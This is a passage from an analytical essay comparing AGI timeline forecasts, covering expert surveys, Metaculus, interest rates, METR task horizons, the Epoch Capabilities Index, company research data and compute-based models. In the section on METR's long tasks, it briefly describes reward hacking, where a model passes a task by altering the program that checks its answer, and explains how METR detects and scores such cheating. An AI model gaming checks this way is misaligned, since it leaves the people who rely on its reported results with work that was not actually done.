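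His other change was to take the median probability for each year instead of the mean. Suppose five people give FAOL a 0%, 0%, 5%, 80% and 95% chance by some date. The mean is 36%, although three of the five think it almost impossible by then. The median is 5%, which doesn't reflect how confident the other two are. In the actual responses for 2080 and 2100, one large group of researchers gives FAOL a probability close to 0% and another gives it a probability close to 100%.

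Neither method is clearly right, and Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is better. Some statisticians prefer to average the odds, which gives more weight to the difference between 1% and 0.1%. That does not work here because many participants answered 0% or 100%, and a single such answer determines the result.

Using the mean instead of the median also changes when a forecast reaches a high probability. The mean FAOL forecast reaches 80% only in 2843, because a minority of participants thought FAOL would take many centuries or never happen.

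The same 2023 survey therefore gives different chances by the end of 2051, depending on how its results are reported. The HLMI average is slightly over 50%, the FAOL average is 20%, and Adamczewski's combination is a little over 20%. Readers usually see only the highest of these. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the survey. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both the HLMI and FAOL dates, and 13 gave neither.

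I would not conclude that the lower figures are correct.

Treating HLMI and FAOL as one question assumes that the participants saw them that way, and some may have had good reasons to think an occupation is more than a list of tasks. But quoting 2047 or 2042 without the FAOL date leaves out half of the evidence about what these researchers expect.

Averages also hide how much the researchers disagree. In Adamczewski's combined results, a quarter of participants gave full automation less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. The 95% confidence interval that AI Impacts publishes around its average curve is narrow because the sample is large. It shows only how precisely the average opinion has been measured. An interval wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

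### Who takes part

A response rate of 15% could bias the results if people with unusual views were more likely to answer. The organisers tried to prevent this by paying participants, sending reminders and describing the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 finished the survey. Only 7.6% of participants had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, so enthusiasts could not have dominated the results.

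The team also compared respondents with non-respondents. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, and those who did expected HLMI earlier than other respondents did. A representative sample would therefore probably have produced a slightly earlier forecast.

These checks cannot detect a bias that affects everyone on the invitation list. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field. People who think AI is a dead end seldom make a career of it, so they would be missing from AI Impacts' list.

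The latest round may have the opposite problem, with too few researchers from the leading AI companies. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses (about 10%), and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks researchers at those companies are probably underrepresented because the companies now publish less at the conferences that supply the invitation list. The people who have seen the newest systems are therefore less likely to be asked. Including them would not necessarily make the average more accurate, because they also have more reason to believe in their employers' plans.

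Grace and colleagues describe their participants as experts in AI research who may lack general forecasting skill. Grace thinks people should treat their forecasts as rough estimates, but she considers them better than the unstated guesses governments would otherwise rely on.

### A panel that will vote on the answer

AI Impacts draws a new sample for each round and has no plan to score respondents' forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute instead surveys the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and superforecasters, with members of the public for comparison.

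The panel answered its questions about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. These questions are about the panel's own future judgement, because AGI counts as having arrived once more than half of the members agree that it has.

A future vote avoids the need to test a system in every desk job in the economy, which nobody could do. But people are then forecasting the panel's decision as well as the technology. A member might expect a system to meet the definition in 2045 but expect her colleagues to argue about it until 2050. The panel's membership will also change, and nobody knows who will be voting in 2050. If the public has called some system AGI for years by then, voters may not check carefully whether it meets the cost limit.

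Forecasts of votes are also easy to misreport. Suppose Ana is certain that exactly 40% of the panel will say AGI exists in 2040, while Ben thinks there is a 40% chance that everyone will say so and a 60% chance that nobody will. Both expect an average of 40% of the panel to say yes, but Ana gives a majority no chance, while Ben gives it 40%. Reporting the expected share of votes as the probability of the event would make these two forecasts look the same. The institute's AGI question avoids this confusion because members give the chance of a majority directly.

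The median superforecaster, like the median expert, put the chance of a majority before 2100 at 80%, but gave a slightly earlier conditional median, 2047 instead of 2050. Multiplying each of the experts' conditional figures by 80% gives their overall chances and the hazard rates behind them:

| By the end of | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance | Hazard rate since the previous row |
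|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% | 1.7% a year |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% | 2.6% a year |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% | 2.7% a year |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% | 2.0% a year |

The first hazard rate covers the period from the start of 2027. The rates are fairly level. The experts' answers imply that if AGI has not already arrived, it is about as likely to arrive in a given year of the 2050s as in a given year of the 2040s. They also imply that the years before 2040 are the least likely of the next 40. Someone who expected current methods either to lead to AGI soon or to fail would give the next ten years a higher rate than later decades, as Ruth's invented forecast does.

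Here too, individual forecasts vary widely around the median. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports the panel's 2025 forecasts of whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a handful of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% or higher, and another quarter put it at about 30% or lower. Portfolio adds that the median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do, while the public expects less than the experts on most questions.

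Because the institute surveys the same people repeatedly, it can measure how individuals change their minds. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, members used the writer Nate Silver's scale to forecast how important AI would be in 2040. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Among all participants, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

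These changes are small for nine months in which AI advanced quickly. They suggest that much of the movement in public debate does not reflect large changes of mind among the panelists. But the scale is coarse, so a panelist could move her date for AGI ten years earlier without changing her answer about 2040 by a full level.

In the simpler Cybernews poll, each researcher chose one period. According to Playtech, 24.3% expected AGI within two years, 19.4% in three to five years, and 3.9% never. The results do not show how confident the researchers were, so although two-thirds chose five years or less or answered that AGI already exists, this does not mean there is a two-thirds chance of AGI by 2031.

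### Metaculus and Samotsvety

A survey records what people thought when they answered it, whereas Metaculus users can change their forecasts whenever they like. Each user spreads probability over possible dates, and the site combines these forecasts into a community forecast, giving more weight to recent ones. It also scores users when a question resolves, which gives them an incentive to be careful, one that survey participants lack.

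That reason is weaker for AGI, because forecasts may not be scored for decades. The community forecast can also move when nobody has changed their mind, because new users join and the forecasts of people who have lost interest count for less.

Grace and colleagues quote a Metaculus median for AGI of 2039 in 2023, which had moved to 2031 by 2025. In July 2026, Metaculus's own list of questions showed a median of October 2032, from about 1,900 forecasters, for the "first general AI system", a question whose criteria include assembling a model car. If these three figures refer to the same question, the median moved about eight years earlier between 2023 and 2025, then slightly later by July 2026. The July 2026 median for "weakly general AI", which doesn't require a robot, was August 2028.

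With a median of 2032, the community's chance of AGI by the end of 2051 must be well above 50%, but the median alone does not give the exact figure. If the hazard rate were constant, a median six years away would imply about 94%. The community's figure is probably lower, because forecasters usually leave more probability for late dates than a constant rate would, as Kokotajlo does.

Samotsvety is a small group of forecasters with strong records in public tournaments. According to Grace and colleagues, its 2023 median forecast for AGI was 2043, close to that year's Metaculus figure and to AI Impacts' HLMI date of 2047. Grace and colleagues also list personal medians of 2040 and 2060 from two analysts who had studied the question closely.

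The agreement between these groups is weaker evidence than it looks, because their members read one another's work, follow the same news and often know the same people. If all of them misjudged what language models would be able to do, averaging their forecasts would not remove the error. Their definitions of AGI also differed, so groups that gave similar dates may have expected different things of the technology.

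### Interest rates as a forecast

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2024), by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish, uses long-term interest rates to infer what investors expect from AI. People who lend money for 30 years are also betting on the future, and they usually have more at stake than survey participants.

The argument concerns the real interest rate, the rate after inflation. If people expect AI to make them much richer, they have less reason to save now, because an extra dollar will matter less to them later. If they expect AI to kill everyone, they also have less reason to save, because they won't be alive to spend the money. In both cases, borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract savings. Long-term rates were low at the time, so Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that investors did not expect either outcome within the next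 few decades.

A standard formula in economics gives the size of the effect:

*r* = *ρ* + *γg* + *δ*.

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, and *δ* is the yearly chance that everyone dies. With *ρ* at 1%, *γ* at 1, growth at 2% and no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3%. If everyone were certain that growth would rise to 20% a year, the interest rate would be 21%.

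A 30-year interest rate reflects expected growth over the whole period. Suppose everyone knows that growth will stay at 2% for 20 years and then, because of AGI, rise to 20% for the last ten. Average growth is 8%, so the 30-year rate should be 9% instead of 3%. Lenders who were sure of AGI in the 2040s would already demand much higher rates.

Lenders who thought AGI merely possible would not demand much higher interest rates. A payment in 30 years is worth most to them if AGI never comes, because they will then be poorer, and they set rates with this in mind. If they give the same AGI scenario a 40% chance, the rate in this example rises only from 3% to about 4.4%. If AGI would kill everyone after 20 years instead of making them rich, a 40% chance raises the rate to about 4.7%. Low rates are therefore good evidence that markets are not sure of AGI, but much weaker evidence against a probability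 like the one the Forecasting Research Institute's experts give.

Many other things can also move long-term rates by a percentage point or two, including government borrowing, ageing populations and central bank policy. Even a rise caused by AI is hard to interpret, because companies that borrow hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres may push rates up whether or not their investment produces AGI.

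The link between growth and saving could also fail. If the owners of AI companies receive most of the gains, ordinary savers may not expect to be richer. People who fear for their jobs might save more, which would push rates down as AGI approached. If the economic effects take decades to follow the technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, AGI could arrive without the burst of growth the argument requires.

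A more basic objection is that bond traders may not have thought seriously about AGI. Defenders of the argument reply that anyone who had, and was right, could bet on higher rates and profit once other traders agreed, even before AGI arrived. This is a fair challenge to someone who is certain that AGI is near. But few investors can hold a losing position for ten years, and the profits would be of little use if human extinction soon followed.

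Whether markets and researchers seem to disagree also depends on which survey result one uses. Market prices that imply no transformation for 30 years conflict with the researchers' HLMI date of 2047, but not obviously with their other date, 2116. Adamczewski lists the interest-rate paper among those that quote only the HLMI date.

### The implied chances by 2051

Most of these groups did not give a probability for the end of 2051, so the figures below are rough conversions. The figures for the latest AI Impacts round are based on the assumption that the average curves kept their 2023 shape and shifted to match the new 50% dates. Those for the superforecasters are based on the assumption that their probability rises as fast after the median year as the experts' does.

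| Source | Date of answer | What has to exist | Median date | Implied chance by the end of 2051 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, HLMI | December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 | 55–60% |
| AI Impacts, FAOL | December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | 2098 | A little over 20% |
| Adamczewski's combination | October 2023 | Either of the above, with equal weight | 2073 | A little over 20% |
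| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than most professionals at desk work, by the panel's vote | Later 2050s | About 41% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | Mid-2050s | About 45% |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | A system that passes three tests on a screen and builds a model car | October 2032 | Well over 50%, at most about 94% |
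| Samotsvety | 2023 | AGI, by the group's own definition | 2043 | Over 50% |

The HLMI figure is slightly too high as an ordinary forecast because participants had to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science. The interest-rate argument is not in the table because its result depends on assumptions about growth and saving that nobody can measure well.

Definitions explain some of the spread, but not in the expected direction. HLMI is a stricter standard than the institute's AGI, so it should be less likely by 2051, yet the researchers gave it a higher chance. The two figures for the latest AI Impacts round differ by more than 30 percentage points, although both come from researchers on the same invitation list in the same month. At least part of the disagreement between sources must therefore come from the questions rather than from what people know about AI.

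Averaging does not remove an error that nearly everyone shares. It helped in the 25-year study by Tetlock and colleagues because individual errors were largely random. If a question's wording leads nearly everyone to give a later date, the average shifts later too, and asking 20,000 people instead of 2,000 would not change that.

Question wording matters less for measuring change, because AI Impacts has used almost identical questions in every round. The move from 2061 to 2042 therefore probably reflects a real shift in researchers' opinions, even if neither date is a good estimate.

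Large revisions do not by themselves show that forecasters are unreliable. Someone who gives an event a 40% chance must eventually move to 0% or 100%. For a well-calibrated forecaster, the expected sum of the squared changes is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. Six changes of 20 percentage points each would add up to that amount, so a few large revisions over 25 years are normal.

Predictable revisions are more worrying. A forecaster who knows that she will probably raise her estimate next year should raise it today. The HLMI date has moved earlier three times in a row, which might suggest that researchers react too slowly to evidence, but the record is too short to show that the next revision will also be towards an earlier date. If each move were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time. The FAOL date moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022 before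 moving earlier, and the Metaculus median has recently moved slightly later.

AI Impacts could learn more from a cheap experiment than from another large sample. It could ask some participants about both HLMI and FAOL, using both forms of the question, and then show them where their answers conflict. Participants who then settled on a single forecast would at least have resolved the contradiction themselves, instead of leaving it to whoever reports the average.

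## Extending the measured trends

Forecasters who distrust surveys can instead extrapolate from measured improvements in AI systems. Single tests are little use for this because models soon reach the top score. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, an exam covering subjects from genetics to international law. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, which leaves almost no room for improvement because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. METR's task horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are two attempts at measures that stay useful for longer.

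### How METR measures a task horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, a method it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It hires people with about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and times them on a set of tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR records two hours. The shortest tasks, such as recalling a point of programming syntax, take a few seconds. Speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes about eight hours.

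An AI model then attempts each task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which predicts the chance of success from the human time. One way to write it is

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*β*),

where *t* is the length of the task, *β* is the steepness of the curve and *H* is the 50% task horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. If *H* is four hours and *β* is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a 16-hour task. Its 80% task horizon is therefore one hour.

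A model with a four-hour task horizon usually finishes much faster than a person, so the figure does not mean that it works alone for four hours. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, and it does not have an even chance on every four-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every attempt at about a third of them, failed every attempt at about another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

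| Model | Released | 50% task horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, the part of the fitting procedure that keeps a curve from following the data too closely. The correction lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours before the correction.

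The estimated growth rate depends on the starting year. METR (2026) gave doubling times of about 196 days since 2019, 131 since 2023 and 89 since 2024. It calculated them in January, before the correction, so true recent growth is probably a little slower.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents METR's newest measurements, which add much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that the task horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

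Astra's result gives a rough check on the January rates. Astra came out about seven months after Opus 4.6. In that time, the task horizon would have grown from 12 hours to about 62 hours if it doubled every 89 days, 37 hours if every 131 days, and 25 hours if every 196 days. Astra's result of a working week, or 40 hours, is closest to the 131-day estimate. The comparison is loose because METR changed its tasks in between.

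### From 12 hours to a working year

A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 167 times the 12 hours of Opus 4.6. Reaching it takes about 7.4 doublings.

| Doubling time | Time needed | Date, counting from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.8 years | Late 2027 |
| 131 days | 2.6 years | Autumn 2028 |
| 196 days | 4.0 years | Early 2030 |

These dates illustrate what the rates imply. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. With a doubling time of 131 days, that uncertainty alone puts the date anywhere from 1.8 to 3.1 years after the starting point. The calculation also assumes a constant rate, although the rate has already changed once, and a small error in the rate causes a larger error in the forecast the further ahead it reaches.

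METR defends fitting a steady exponential because straight-line and hyperbolic growth fitted the models released up to March 2025 much worse. It also rejects S-curves like the one Ge and colleagues fitted, partly because it has seen no slowdown. Its other reason is that the early part of an S-curve looks so much like an exponential that tiny changes in the data can move the predicted ceiling enormously. This argument gives good reason to doubt any particular ceiling, but weaker reason to believe that none exists.

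Equal steps on METR's scale may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Fithian found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed most of this easier range between GPT-4 and o1, so some of the apparent speed of progress in 2023 and 2024 may come from the choice of scale. Outside that range, Fithian found roughly the steady relationship METR assumes, which makes the later doublings easier to compare.

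### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index needs no human timings. Its statistical model places AI systems and benchmarks on one scale, with an ability *C* for each system and a difficulty *D* for each benchmark. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong systems from weak ones. Take two invented benchmarks with *a* at 0.1 and difficulties of 140 and 160. A model with an ability of 150 should score 73% on the easier one and 27% on the harder. Epoch AI looks for the abilities and difficulties that best match all the known scores together. Since the benchmarks overlap in time, it can compare models from 2023 and 2026 even if no single test suits both.

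OpenAI keeps its own version of the index, which has grown by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. That is slightly faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since reasoning models arrived.

Among models that METR has measured, the 80% task horizon has doubled with each rise of about five ECI points. At that ratio, the 6 points a year gained by models without reasoning would mean a doubling every ten months. A gain of 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points a year would mean one every 3.7 months. The last two rates are close to METR's recent ones, but this is partly to be expected, because forecasters derived the five-point ratio from models measured on both scales.

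The two measures can still give different impressions of a single model. Mythos Preview's task horizon caused alarm when METR published it in May 2026. Marcus pointed out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the same model was not far above trend on the ECI, which covers a broader range of tests.

### A line drawn to 2051

Even at the 196-day rate, the 50% task horizon would double about 47 times in 25 years. It would grow from 12 hours to roughly 640 billion working years, or about 180 years of work for the world's present workforce. METR counts only coherent pieces of work that people cannot split up and do in parallel, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks. Nobody could time a person on a single task lasting a century, so the projected horizon would become impossible to measure long before 2051.

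The ECI has the opposite problem. Another 25 years at 14 points a year would add 350 points to the best score, and nobody knows what a model with that score could do. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI has a proper vertical axis. One point on a benchmark may stand for a trivial improvement or an enormous one, whereas one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on a thermometer. On this view, scores can rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another. If Lewis is right, exponential growth in a measure may not mean exponential growth in the ability behind it.

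A forecast for a window of years can hold even if the trend slows considerably. To reach a working year within 25 years, the task horizon would need to double only once every 3.4 years, about one-sixth of its average rate since 2019. Someone who expects a severe slowdown could therefore still expect AI to do year-long software projects by 2051.

Whether such a system would be AGI is a separate judgement. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that METR's first results gave little evidence about AGI, beyond some against the most aggressive forecasts, and complained that people had taken them as confirmation of AGI within five years. METR itself warns that an eight-hour task horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs, since the tasks it tests come almost entirely from software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

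### Too few long tasks, and some cheating

METR can estimate a model's 50% point well only if its suite contains both tasks the model usually solves and tasks it usually fails. By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that models usually failed. The January update had raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but the hardest still took people only about 30 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 8 hours or 20. METR now warns that estimates above 16 hours from that suite are unreliable.

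New long tasks are expensive because METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, which comes to at least $8,000 for one person's attempt at a 160-hour task. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks away from their jobs to do it. The November suite covers longer tasks, but METR estimated the human times for some of its tasks, so a forecast that extends the trend from there depends on those estimates.

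A model can also pass a task without doing it, for example by changing the program that checks its answer, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for it with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several human reviewers then settle the disputed scores. Their decisions can change the measured success rate substantially when there are few long tasks. Suppose a model passes 10 of 20, three of them by cheating. Its success rate is 50% if reviewers accept all ten, 35% if they count the cheating as failure, and 41% if they drop the three tasks.

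None of these figures is definitively correct. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, when it may never have tried. But for someone deciding whether to delegate work, a cheated result is no more useful than a failed one.

### Half the time or nearly always

METR's headline figures are for tasks that a model completes in half its attempts. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the model had a 50% task horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The first is nearly 11 times the second, a gap of 3.4 doublings. If both horizons grow at the same rate, models will reach 80% reliability on tasks of a given length between ten months and 1.8 years after they reach 50%, depending on which of METR's three rates holds.

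Marcus objects that 50% success is a low bar that does not address reliability, and that there are no data at 95% or 99%. METR does not publish a 99% task horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Extending the curve fitted to Opus 4.5's two published points (*β* of about 0.58) gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, which provides a rough idea of the difficulty. The real figure could be quite different, since a couple of flawed tasks would be enough to distort an estimate at such a high success rate.

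How much this matters depends on the consequences of a failure. A company cannot use an accountant that gets one set of books in five wrong. But if an AI system solved one important scientific problem in ten, and people could recognise the correct solutions, the nine failures would hardly matter. Lewis similarly argues that any success rate at all on breakthroughs would be transformative. The 50% and 80% lines are therefore relevant to different kinds of work, and a definition of AGI that covers nearly all work needs both.

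### Work that a computer can grade

METR chose tasks that a program can score. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that this makes the benchmark almost worthless as a guide to whether AI can replace human workers. He cites METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from ordinary jobs. The tasks don't involve working with other people or agents, seldom require using a limited resource sparingly, and rarely penalize mistakes. Witkin also thinks the people METR timed were too few and too unrepresentative to set a human standard.

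METR accepts much of the first complaint. It found that AI agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of using an automatic test. It also thinks its testers took longer than an expert would at work, because they didn't know the projects. It describes a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours.

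For a forecast, the important dispute is whether AI is improving at messy work as fast as it is at software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, though the time horizons differed greatly and METR considered many of these data less robust. If the time horizon for some necessary skill is a hundredth of that for software but grows as fast, it lags by 6.6 doublings, which is 1.6 years at a doubling time of 89 days and 3.6 years at 196 days. If that skill is hardly improving, the software trend cannot be used to date AGI.

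One reason to fear the second possibility is that much of the progress in programming and mathematics has come from trial-and-error training, which is harder to apply to choosing a research direction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, explains that nobody may know for months whether such a choice was good.

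METR's November update included some tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and according to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results are from one date, so they show a gap but not whether it is closing.

### Naam's comparison with real research

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compared the benchmark trends with records of work inside AI companies. He concluded that the famous charts badly mislead people about how capable AI is now and how fast it is improving.

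His argument begins with forecasts based on the charts. METR's 80% task horizon had reached four hours with Mythos Preview, and forecasters applied the five-point rule to later models' ECI scores to estimate their horizons. The original *AI 2027* scenario was more aggressive. By late 2026, AI would complete tasks that take months, and by the end of 2027, it would complete tasks that take more than a year.

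Naam then turns to the companies' data on tasks their researchers actually gave to AI. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The ECI-based estimates, roughly six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, were still 41 and 33 times too long, and *AI 2027* was off by a factor of more than 100.

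Some of the gap was expected. Naam credits METR and the AI Futures Project with acknowledging that an expert familiar with a project might work up to ten times faster than METR's testers, so a ten-hour METR task could take an OpenAI researcher one hour. That difference in speed would still leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

He also accepts that exponential growth can close even a hundredfold gap in about seven doublings. The 33-fold gap at OpenAI is five doublings, which would take a year and a half at the latest METR rate and 2.7 years at the 196-day rate. The most important part of his case is therefore his finding that the 80% length at OpenAI rose far more slowly between June and October than the charts implied, so real work was falling further behind.

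### What the companies' figures support

OpenAI published its first data of this sort in September, in *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at each task, and researchers compared the results by how long they estimated a person would have needed. Success rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had required someone to intervene. In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement is consistent with the data on interventions because OpenAI's definition of the intern allows for human direction.

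OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a follow-up with the same main title, counted tasks that agents completed on their own. Its March and October figures allow a rough check on Naam. The last two rows below come from drawing METR's type of curve through the two success rates, with the brackets placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
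| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October result at 80% success happens to match Naam's, even without his adjustment. The growth figures at that level also support him, since task length increased only about 30% in seven months. At 50% success, however, it grew 2.6-fold, doubling every five months, which is close to METR's benchmark trend. On these figures, AI improved quickly at long tasks it had usually failed but remained unreliable at short ones.

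The 80% estimates are fragile because they lie far below both brackets. If October's success on the shorter tasks had been 48% instead of 46%, the same calculation would give 26 minutes. Naam worked from a more detailed series, so his result should be steadier, though it still depends on how he corrected for bad requests and tool failures.

The Google figure is harder to assess because it is Naam's reading of a chart that Google DeepMind released with its Gemini Argon model. It can support his claim that real tasks are shorter than benchmark tasks, but it provides no evidence about growth because the chart covers a single period.

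OpenAI's data also mix very different kinds of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor a training run, 35% of requests to launch one, and 25% of requests to write code for running finished models. A change in the mix of requests can change the average success rate even if the AI stays the same. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. The figures understate progress if researchers began delegating harder work of the same length, and overstate it if they learned to avoid tasks the agents do badly.

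Agents with a low 80% length can still be useful, because even an agent that fails half the time can save hours if its work is quick to check. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer using a model from 2024. The researchers work for the company that built the model, but they also use it every day.

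Naam's evidence is strongest against treating a benchmark task horizon as the length of job an employer could give an AI, and weaker as a guide to the next 25 years. If the trend in the rough OpenAI figures continued, AI would reach 2,000-hour tasks about four years after October 2026 at 50% success and 20 years after at 80%. If the October figure for the shorter tasks were 48%, the estimate for 80% success would be seven years.

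## Models of compute, spending and AI-assisted research

A trend in AI scores continues only as long as its causes do. The main causes are the computing power, or compute, that developers use for training, the efficiency of their training methods and, increasingly, AI's help with research. Forecasters who model these causes can examine what would happen if one of them changed, which they can't do by extrapolating from past scores alone.

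### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known early forecast of this kind in 2020. She estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system, meaning one with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Her forecast is the date when a developer could first afford that much. In her model, the requirement falls as training methods improve, and the amount a developer can afford rises as chips get cheaper and budgets grow.

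Cotra based her estimates of the computation required on biology. A human brain performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a person is about 10^9 seconds old at 30, so a brain performs about 10^24 operations by that age. All animal brains over the course of evolution performed about 10^41 operations. Her other estimates fell between these two, and she put most of her weight on those that combined a brain-sized neural network with the amount of training data such a network might need.

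Ajeya Cotra assumed that compute per dollar would double every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. She expected the largest training budget to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years. Under these assumptions, effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra compute, grows about 2.5-fold a year from 2025. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050.

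The inputs have grown much faster than that. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. Together, these multiply effective compute by about 13 each year. If AGI needed 10^8 times as much effective compute as developers can afford today, it would be 20 years away at Cotra's rate and about seven at this faster rate. In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast to 2040.

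The computing requirement has been harder to check than the inputs. Several language models passed 10^24 training operations in 2022 without transforming the economy, but this counts against only the lowest estimate, and only if it is taken literally. Critics such as Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the brain's use of computation is weak evidence of how much a machine with a different design would need. The highest estimate is 10^17 times the lowest, so the forecast depends heavily on how the forecaster weights the estimates.

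### When compute growth slows

Training compute cannot keep growing at its recent rate for long. If it grows 4.5-fold a year and better chips provide 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year, spending has to triple annually. A developer that spends $1 billion on a training run in 2026 would need to spend $81 billion in 2030, $2.2 trillion in 2033 and $59 trillion in 2036, about twice the annual output of the United States. Electricity sets a similar limit. A one-gigawatt data centre uses about as much power as a large nuclear reactor supplies, and if its demand doubled every year, it would exceed the average consumption of the United States in about nine years.

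Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that power, chips and data would allow training compute to keep growing at about its historical rate until 2030, when the largest training run could use some 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. Many forecasters therefore expect a slowdown around that year. Local opposition to data centres could make it come sooner. Cunningham and colleagues note that in the first three months of 2026, developers cancelled at least 20 American projects after local opposition. Revenue growth could delay the slowdown, since revenue at the leading AI companies has roughly tripled each year, but investors still fund most of these companies' spending and may lose patience.

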